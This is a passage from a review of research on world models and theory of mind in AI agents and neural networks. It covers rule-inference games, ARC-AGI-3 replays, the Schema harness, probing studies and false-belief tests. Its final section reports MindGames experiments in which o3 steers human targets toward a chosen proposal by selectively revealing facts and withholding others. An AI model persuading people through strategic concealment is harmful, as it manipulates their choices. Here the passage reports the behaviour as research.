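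| Player | Games won | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, playing directly | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, playing directly | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with program search | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with Bayesian weighing | 27% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with Bayesian weighing | 16% | 81% |
| Specialised program | 92% | 71% |
| People (six games) | 73% | 54% |

The agent with the most accurate predictions won only 16% of its games, while people won 73% with predictions barely better than chance. Low accuracy is compatible with winning, because a player who chooses informative scenes should make many wrong predictions. Suppose a player has narrowed the rule down to "an odd number of pieces" or "at least one red piece", and thinks they are equally likely. A scene with a single red piece obeys both rules, so the player will predict correctly and learn nothing. A scene with two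 red pieces obeys only the second, so the player has a 50% chance of being wrong but will learn which rule is right.

*Playing ZendoWorld* also measures how many bits of information about the rule each scene should provide, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The specialised program's scenes averaged 0.54 bits and random scenes 0.39. The agents built around GPT-5.6 Terra averaged less than 0.25, partly because they often repeated scenes. By this measure, the agents would have learned more by building scenes at random, though the figures depend on which rules the researchers' calculation treats as plausible.

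Part of the agents' difficulty was interpreting the images. When the researchers replaced the images with exact descriptions, Terra's win rate in direct play rose from 34% to 59%, and the win rate of Gemma 4 with program search rose from 11% to 56%. Even then, Bayesian weighing helped little, and no agent with a general-purpose model came close to the specialised program.

None of these language models was among the strongest available in July 2026, and the two GPT models used low reasoning effort. The results are therefore better evidence that knowing the rule and predicting are different abilities than evidence of the limits of AI. People also played fewer games than the agents, but on the six games that both played, people won more often, especially when the rule was complicated, such as "a pyramid touching an upright piece".

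### Using a rule on a new board

Another sign of a general model is that a player can apply a rule in situations it hasn't practised. Mathew, Wang and colleagues studied this in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), using small neural networks that learned only by trial and error. The networks were not language models, but the researchers could control everything the networks had seen.

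The game has a 6 by 6 board with nine coloured shapes and a bucket at each corner. The player moves the shapes into the buckets one at a time and learns only whether the game accepts each move. For example, a rule may specify a bucket for each colour or require the player to fill the buckets in clockwise order.

Some networks received the board as a grid with separate layers for each colour and shape. The researchers trained these networks with shapes only on alternate squares, like the white squares of a chessboard, and then allowed shapes on any square. Error rates typically rose from 25–35% to 55–75%, because the networks had largely learned what to do on particular squares. For rules that assign each quarter of the board to a bucket, error rates exceeded 80%, which is worse than the 75% expected from picking buckets at random.

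Other networks received a list of objects, each with its colour, shape and position. Mathew and colleagues trained these networks with nine objects and tested them with 16. Performance held up fairly well on rules about colours and shapes but dropped more on rules about order. The two tests differ, so they don't show directly that one kind of network generalises better.

Another experiment on the same task tested whether practice with simple rules helped each kind of network learn a combined one. One combined rule was to take objects in reading order and use the nearest bucket. After practising its two parts separately, the object-list networks needed about a fifth of the usual number of moves to learn it, while the grid networks gained little. With another combined rule, unrelated practice made the object-list networks take more than three times as long.

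That second rule also complicates the comparison, because practice on just one of its parts cut the grid networks' learning time to about 13% of normal. Mathew and colleagues call their work exploratory because they made hundreds of comparisons with few runs of each. Still, their results suggest that how a learner represents the game strongly affects what it can reuse, even when it can eventually follow the rule on familiar boards.

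### What the records of failed games show

Language models that play ARC-AGI-3 usually write an explanation with each action, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. ARC Prize examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to look for where a model's reasoning departed from it, and checked the findings by hand.

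The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had discovered both turning and pouring, but it never combined them into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about matching a key to a target, was the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted actions testing that idea. People also rely on games they know, but these models kept treating a new game as a familiar one long after the evidence contradicted this.

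The third failure was winning a level without learning the rule, as in ka59. A variation of this happened in ar25, where the player moves shapes and mirrors so that the shapes and their reflections cover a target. Opus 4.7 understood the reflections almost at once and won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror could move, but then turned to theories about punching holes.

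Opus 4.7 tended to fail by committing to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right one and then abandon it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This difference between the models is less certain than the individual cases, because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs. ARC Prize had to use separate runs that encouraged it to explain itself.

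### Astra's notes and tools

GPT-6 Astra's notes from September 2026 are far more precise. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured parts, one of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with 8 and 10 standing for colours. In wa30, a note records the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player is facing west and carrying nothing.

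These examples mostly record the current situation and what to do next. The instruction to shorten part 8 would be useless to someone who didn't know how to shorten it, so Astra must have kept that knowledge somewhere. In s5i5, some of it was in the notes, which also list the button coordinates for each operation.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added programs to fight and to predict where patrols would go. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. A program that makes predictions is better evidence of a world model than a note, because anyone can run it on a new situation and check whether it is right.

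### Schema: writing the game as a program

Zeng and colleagues made this practice the basis of their harness, Schema, which they published in September 2026. It is a form of program induction, like EMPA, but the language model writes ordinary code instead of choosing from a fixed list of rules. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current screen, an action and anything the program remembers from earlier, and predicts the next screen.
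2. The harness replays the whole history of the game through the program and reports every wrong prediction. The model revises the program and tries again.
3. The model chooses a target, and the harness searches inside the program for actions that would reach it. The target can be a win, a step on the way, or a situation that would test a doubtful rule. The search uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the chosen actions one at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest and returns the result to the model.

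The model decides when to use each step, and it can also choose actions without a search.

In one level of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. In a replay, the program accounted for 138 of the 139 recorded actions. After the model added a rule for the colour change, the program accounted for all 139. A search then found a 15-step solution after examining 795 different states.

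Passing the replay isn't enough, because a program that simply stored the 139 results would also pass but couldn't predict the result of the next action. Schema catches some bad theories in step 4, when their predictions fail. It can also design tests in advance, as it did in a DiG-bench game about strings of letters. The game had accepted "a", so Astra, running in Schema, first guessed that valid strings end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", Astra changed the rule to strings that start and end in "a". After the game accepted "ac", Astra tried "more a's than b's". It checked this rule with three new strings, then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

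The method suits games in which the same action always has the same result. In the treasure hunt, even a correct program would often mispredict the bar, because part of the reading is random. Schema would need to calculate how unlikely a reading was, as EMPA can with its probabilities, instead of treating every mismatch as an error.

### Which parts of Schema matter

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, up from 58.7% in Claude Code. It won all 25 games instead of 14, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Fable 5 could also write and run programs in Claude Code, so that ability alone can't explain the gain.

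To find out where it does come from, Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time. They tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Written description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check after each action | 52.4% |

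Two games show what the replay and the search contribute. Without the replay, the model revised its program for ar25 to handle a new level. The program had predicted all 16 recorded actions from the first level, but after the revision it predicted only one. Without the search, the model reached a level of ls20 with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for complete Schema.

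The check after each action keeps the harness from continuing a plan based on a false assumption. In another level of ls20, the model planned 43 actions on the assumption that refuelling stations could be used again. The first action showed that a used station disappears. Without the check, the harness carried out the other 42 actions, and the player ran out of energy.

The size of each effect is uncertain. With complete Schema, Opus 4.8 averaged 84.8% on the same ten games in the main experiment, almost 12 points more than in this comparison. Differences between runs, or in how long they were allowed to last, may therefore affect the score about as much as some of Schema's parts do.

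The best evidence that Schema's programs contain reusable rules comes from MazeBench, the three-dimensional world of 256 rooms. In one room, Astra discovered that a player on ice slides until something stops them or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a new room with an ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program but left all 58 existing functions and classes unchanged. A search found a 38-action route to the gem, and the program correctly predicted the result of each action. By then the harness had compressed the conversation at least 35 times, so the rule was stored in the program and not just in the model's recent context.

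### Credit for the model and the harness

Schema doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the language model has to identify what matters, write the program and decide what to test. A better model scores higher with the same harness. On the public games, Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% with Schema, 13 percentage points below Fable 5.

A strong model can also do much of this work without Schema. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with a harness that preserved its reasoning but gave it no tools for building or checking programs. Zeng and colleagues also ran Astra three times on the 21 public DiG-bench games at each level of reasoning effort. At medium effort, it won an average of 8.7 games with a basic harness and 19.3 with Schema. At maximum effort, the averages were 18.0 and 20.3. Schema seems to provide a discipline that Astra can partly supply itself by reasoning for longer.

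The advantage may last longer in bigger worlds, where an agent has more to forget. After about 20,700 actions in MazeBench, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex, though this compares only one run of each.

Whether to credit the harness depends partly on what one wants to know. Someone choosing a system to explore an unfamiliar environment can judge the neural network and its harness together. Their combined success shows that the network can recognise the game's rules and write them down, which is a considerable ability, but it doesn't show that the network itself contains a model of the game.

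### Whether written notes show what guided a choice

A note can be accurate without influencing Astra's moves. Astra might write that it faces west and then choose its next move by some other process. It scored much higher when the harness also preserved reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, which suggests that the notes leave out a good deal.

Written reasoning can also conflict with behaviour. In the study by Botos and colleagues, language models sometimes described a shorter route and then repeated their old one. In ka59, Opus 4.7 may have used its teleporting theory to choose its winning moves, or it may have written the theory to explain moves it chose for other reasons. Its behaviour on the second level supports the first explanation, because it kept acting on the theory after the theory stopped working.

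Schema's programs are more clearly connected to action. When the harness searches inside a program for a plan, the program's rules determine which plans it can find. Replacing the program with a written description also lowered the score by 14 points. But the model still chooses the target and decides whether to use the plan, and the program doesn't record the reasons for either choice.

Researchers could test whether Astra uses its ordinary notes by replacing "west" with "east" in one of them and keeping everything else the same. If its next move changed to match, that would show Astra was using the note. If the move didn't change, Astra might be ignoring the note, or it might have looked at the screen and noticed the mistake. The best notes to change would therefore be about things the screen no longer shows.

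## World models inside neural networks

An agent's notes and programs are easy to read, but some of what it has learned may exist only as patterns in the very large set of numbers that make up its neural network. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a mathematical reason to expect a world model in the network if the agent is capable enough. Their proof resembles offering the agent a series of bets.

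### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Suppose a stiff lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and the gate then swings shut. An outsider wants to learn this percentage from an agent that has practised with the lever. The outsider gives the agent a goal it can reach in two ways. If the agent starts by pressing a red button, the gate must open at most *k* times in the next ten pulls. If it starts by pressing a blue button, the gate must open more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the lever works, so a competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance of reaching the goal.

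When *k* is 6, blue succeeds 65% of the time and red 35%. When *k* is 7, red succeeds 62% of the time and blue 38%. The agent switches to red at 7, so the outsider estimates that the lever works 7 times out of 10. This also works with an imperfect agent that always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. Such an agent can't choose wrongly here, because 38% is far less than 90% of 62%. It could choose wrongly if the two chances were almost equal, which is one source of error in the estimate. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

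The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always go back to the lever. A game in which a player can waste the only key breaks this assumption.

The theorem also requires a high level of competence, but Richens and colleagues found that less may be enough. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, yet a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments the agent only partly sees and to agents that choose partly at random. The guaranteed estimate is less accurate for agents that randomise.

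The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, since they may pull the lever just because it is the best way to open the gate, whether it works 20% or 90% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the model it contains. A person's choices among many bets could reveal odds that the person couldn't state. Similarly, an agent's choices could be enough for someone to work out the transition function, even if the agent couldn't consult it when planning. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out what the network uses.

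### Reading a board from a network

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

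After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

As the network processes a game, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations, for every move. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from activations. The researchers recorded activations at many points in many games, trained a probe to predict what was on each square at those points, and tested it on positions it hadn't seen.

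Li and colleagues' best probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful baseline because it still preserves some information about the moves, and the probe can learn to work out part of the board itself. A simpler, linear probe, which can only add up the activations with different weights, got at least 20% of squares wrong.

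The linear probe failed because the researchers had trained it to distinguish black discs from white ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. So when a probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form the researchers didn't think of.

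### Testing whether the network uses the board

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating the kind of association a probe finds as evidence of control.

Suppose the moves have put a white disc on square E6. The researchers leave the list of moves unchanged and adjust the activations until the probe classifies the disc as black. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should then predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

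The network's predictions usually matched the altered board. They contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, whereas its original predictions would have contained 2.68. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which the network can't have learned from its training games. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

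There is also some evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model in Richens and colleagues' stricter sense, which covers the effects of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the model represents which discs each move flips, and that editing this information changes its predictions roughly as expected.

Late in a game, though, the network often worked out the legal moves before the layer where it completed its internal board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

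### Good taxi routes and bad maps

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the study of Manhattan taxi rides mentioned earlier, is the main evidence that a network can predict accurately even if its world model is incoherent. The researchers trained networks on sequences listing each ride's start, destination and turns. The rides followed shortest routes, routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, or random paths.

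Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a version of Connect Four in which players fill seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore looked further ahead. In their *compression* test, two routes with the same destination have reached the same corner. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones. In their *distinction* test, the routes have reached different corners, and the network should recognise continuations that are legal from only one of them. A perfect score on each test is 1. The researchers also added detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones.

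| Training rides | Compression | Distinction | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

To reconstruct the map implied by a network's routes, the researchers used real streets wherever possible and added false ones only when a route required them. Even the map from the network trained on random wandering was a tangle of impossible streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own mistakes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the tangle.

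A driver with a perfect map can still produce routes like these by repeatedly losing track of where they are. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that this happens in the network trained on random wandering. For 99.6% of intersections, the taxi's position could be read correctly from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. The researchers also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position more than half of the time.

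The network loses track of the taxi's location because it represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. Long rides that are still far from their destination hardly ever occur in the training data, and on such rides the pattern for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network predicts a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct pattern, the success rate in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had located the taxi correctly at the end of every route, including the 94 pairs that failed, so the problem arose later in the ride.

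This explanation doesn't apply to the other two networks, which were trained on shortest routes. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them. These networks did represent the direction of the destination, which helps a great deal in a city laid out largely as a grid. Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right that these two networks had no accurate map.

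Varied training data may matter more than expert examples. In Othello, too, a network trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the researchers forced it into unusual moves. The training goal also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn produced routes that implied a more coherent map of Manhattan.

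### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might contain a good world model but fail to use it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe", which infers a network's assumptions from how it generalizes from a small amount of data. The probes described above read the network's activations instead.

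In Othello, the test works as follows:

1. The researchers give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train the network further on a few games, using the labels of the boards that those games lead to.
3. They ask it to label other games, then repeat the whole process with new random labels.

A board that wasn't in the small training set has no right label, but a network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same position. Over many repetitions, it should also label different positions differently. After learning to predict Othello moves, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first measure, while an untrained one scored 0.71. On the second measure, the trained network did worse, scoring 0.62 compared with the untrained network's 0.84.

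This is compatible with the success of Nanda and colleagues' probe. A network can represent the board and use it to predict moves, but rely on other features when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues suggest that these features concern which moves are legal. When they trained networks to reproduce whole boards, the boards often contained mistakes that did not change which moves were legal.

They found a more striking failure in a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. Its predicted positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the real ones. The force between a planet and its sun follows from Newton's law,

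F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended on a single mass and ignored distance altogether. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

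In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to the way the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated to the network as distant ones, and it never fully learned how they were arranged. Because it did not represent position accurately, it could hardly calculate distance, let alone the force that depends on distance.

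Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to make their predictions more stable. A network that received up to 100 earlier positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Its activations encoded the planet's elliptical orbit, the shape in Johannes Kepler's earlier description of orbits, almost perfectly, but encoded the force less precisely. A network that could use only the last two positions encoded the force more precisely than the ellipse. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but too few to fit an ellipse.

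The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, so rewarding accurate prediction did not favor representing forces. An ellipse describes an undisturbed orbit very well, but it can't be used to predict what happens if a rocket pushes the planet. The reply also has two limits. Restricting the network to two positions builds in a fact about physics, and Liu and colleagues used probes, which don't establish that the network uses the force or would apply it to a new task.

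### Representing what others believe

A model of a game with characters in it also has to distinguish the true state of the world from what each character believes. Researchers usually study this with false-belief stories, in which an object moves while a character isn't looking.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used linear probes on the attention heads of two language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the current one. The probes could separately identify what a character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. Some heads mainly encoded the reader's view, while others encoded both. Van Duijn and colleagues think the models use these representations, because the result carried over to other tasks. They add that the representations become more reliable in larger models and in models trained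 to follow instructions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information in models that process video as well as text.

A model may represent beliefs without having a part dedicated to them. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) describes a search for the parameters, or adjustable numbers, that matter most for theory of mind. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, changing as little as 0.001% of parameters made performance significantly worse, while random changes did not.

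The evidence doesn't support the Neuroscience News summary's description of these parameters as a specialised subset for theory-of-mind reasoning. The same changes also damaged the models' general understanding of language and their ability to keep track of where things were in a text. The parameters are closely connected to the mechanism that encodes word order. A model that confuses the order of events will get false-belief stories wrong, so lower scores on those stories don't by themselves show damage to a specialised ability for social reasoning.

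A better test compares beliefs with something equally complicated that involves no minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) makes this comparison with photographs and Python code. A photograph still shows an object in its old place after the object has moved. In Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list gives the new values. In each case, the model has to determine whether a record still matches the present state of the world.

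The researchers copied the output of one attention head from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, then measured how far the answer shifted. In Qwen2.5-14B, heads in the middle layers mainly affected whether the model treated a record as outdated, while heads in later layers mainly retrieved the answer. Mostly the same middle-layer heads mattered in all three tasks, and the patterns of effects had correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 between tasks.

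Sahin and colleagues then calculated how activity in 22 of these heads differed between outdated and current photographs. Adding this difference while the model processed a story about beliefs changed its answers slightly more than adding the difference calculated from belief stories. The difference calculated from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer from belief stories to code was weaker, with only 36% of the effect produced by the difference calculated from code.

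The model therefore seems to solve false-belief stories largely with a general mechanism for detecting outdated records. People may do it differently, because one region of the human brain usually responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching their computations, and this kind of evidence is needed to assess the second. But a general mechanism can still represent beliefs, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to minds.

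*Mechanist* (2026) reports that belief-related heads emerge gradually during a model's initial training, which suggests that a prompt draws on an existing ability instead of creating it. Adjusting these heads corrected some wrong answers and made less than 2% of the right ones wrong.

### From small networks to current models

The taxi and orbit networks have between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the language models in the belief studies named here have 7 to 27 billion. Even the two models that Sahin and colleagues examined in November 2026 date from 2024. These findings may not apply to the models that scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

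In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result, from a small network called Othello-GPT, was a quirk of that network.

However, each of these networks learned a single environment from a great many games or rides, and training stored what it learned in its parameters. An agent playing an unfamiliar game usually has to learn the rules in a few hundred moves, without changing its parameters. Any model it forms must be in its temporary activations, its notes or its programs. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that language models can fail to use representations they have formed from the text in their context.

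In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. The compression test checked whether a model accepts the same further clues after two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 often accepted different ones, and scored only 0.21. GPT-4 is now very old, so this score is weak evidence about current models.

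This test uses only a model's answers, so researchers could repeat it on a current model without access to its activations. They could also offer an agent the bets that Richens and colleagues describe. But the taxi networks show that a poor result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have no map, or it might have a good map but have lost track of its position.

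## Tests of whether language models infer beliefs and desires

Sahin and colleagues tested their models with false-belief stories, which psychologists devised in the 1980s to find out when children start to understand that someone can be wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true.

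The same answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. The story appears in many textbooks and articles, so the model may be continuing a familiar text. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them" also gives the right answer, without any reasoning about beliefs. Changing a detail of the story can help to show whether a model is relying on familiar wording. If the box is made of clear glass and stands in front of Sally, she should look in the box, but a model that relies on the usual wording may still choose the basket.

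In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued about whether language models infer beliefs and desires. Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve false-belief stories and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories made models fail. James Strachan and colleagues then compared models with people on a wider range of tests. The models they tested are now obsolete. Later researchers have tried to design tests that models can't pass by repeating memorised answers.

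### Checking whether the answers fit together

A model could have a theory of how minds work that differs from ours. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues therefore tested both whether GPT-4o's answers matched human reasoning and whether they were consistent with one another. They ran the tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of the model.

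In the first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers wrote a prompt for each of the 243 combinations of his beliefs (9), his likes (3) and the real contents (9), and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. They used the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" as its prediction.

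They compared these predictions with a rule-based model of human reasoning that considers beliefs, desires and effort, and with simpler versions that each leave out some of these. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the full model. However, Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he does. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, so always answering "box" would match the full model 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the full model more than with this simple rule, so it probably recognised some of the cases where the walk was worthwhile.

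The second task applies the same logic to films. Jason is at a festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Waiting takes the place of walking. Each fruit problem has an exact counterpart in this task, so someone who applies one general theory to both tasks should give matching answers. The researchers also reversed the questions, giving GPT-4o Jason's action and asking what he believed or liked.

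| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the fruit and film tasks |
|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 |
| His likes | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. The last test checked whether GPT-4o's inferences were consistent with its predictions within each task. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason walked to the basket while believing that the box held only apples, and it infers that he dislikes apples. If the researchers then describe a Jason with that belief and that dislike, GPT-4o should predict that he will walk to the basket. If it predicts the box instead, its prediction contradicts its explanation of his action. GPT-4o was not fully consistent in either task, or on a stricter test that used Bayes' rule to calculate what it should have inferred, given its own predictions.

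An inconsistency of this kind is more informative than a wrong answer. A model that wrongly assumed people enjoy long walks would still pass the consistency test if it made the same assumption when predicting actions and when explaining them. GPT-4o's failure suggests that it predicted and explained actions by partly separate methods, each of which may work well enough on ordinary stories.

Muchovej and colleagues expected almost perfect agreement, but they don't report how consistently people answer the same questions. The two tasks may be less alike than their logic suggests, since 50 steps is a short walk and 90 minutes is a long wait. GPT-4o also answered without the extended reasoning that newer models can use to check one answer against another, so the result doesn't show what those models can do.

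### Finding out what someone wants, then using it

A model can also identify a character's belief correctly but fail to use it when predicting behaviour. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a model can be asked whether she knows it is sour and whether she will buy it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave three small models questions of both kinds. Llama-3.1-8B was right about characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but about their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. The model seems to have systematically predicted that characters would act on facts they didn't know. A reminder about the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, so much of the problem was that the model didn't use what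 it could already recognise. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

In the game MindGames, a persuader has to find out what a target wants and knows, and then act on it. The persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The researchers arranged the effects so that the target starts out preferring, say, proposal C and would prefer B if it knew everything. To make it choose A, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about others. The facts to reveal depend on what the target values and already knows, and in the "hidden" version the persuader can learn this only by asking.

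In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), people and OpenAI's o1-preview each tried to persuade a target. The target in the original study was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything and always chose the best proposal it knew of. People did better than o1-preview by 11 percentage points, but o1-preview did better than people when the researchers told the persuader what the target wanted.

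The 2026 sequel tested o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and added human targets. The targets pretended to have values the researchers had assigned in one experiment and used their own values in another. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Target's values and knowledge | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
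| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

Revealing facts at random would persuade the program at most about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance in the first row. It revealed 5.3 facts per game on average, while people asked more questions and revealed only 2.5. With human targets, o3's lead in the hidden games is too small to be reliable, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. Still, o3 persuaded about half of the role-playing targets in hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around what is in their minds.

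Their data suggest that people often do the same. The researchers calculated whether the messages sent to role-playing targets in hidden games would have persuaded the program. Only 2% would have, whether o3 or a person wrote them. Human targets are easier to persuade because they may volunteer what they want, and because they may choose the proposal the persuader prefers if two look equally good, whereas the program sticks with its first choice. Persuading a cooperative person is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind in either people or language models.

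The games against the program are a stricter test, but they can't show exactly why o3 failed. It may have planned badly over several turns, or coped poorly with a partner that never offers information. Both o1-preview and o3 are also much older than the models that solved ARC-AGI-3.

### Creating beliefs by moving things

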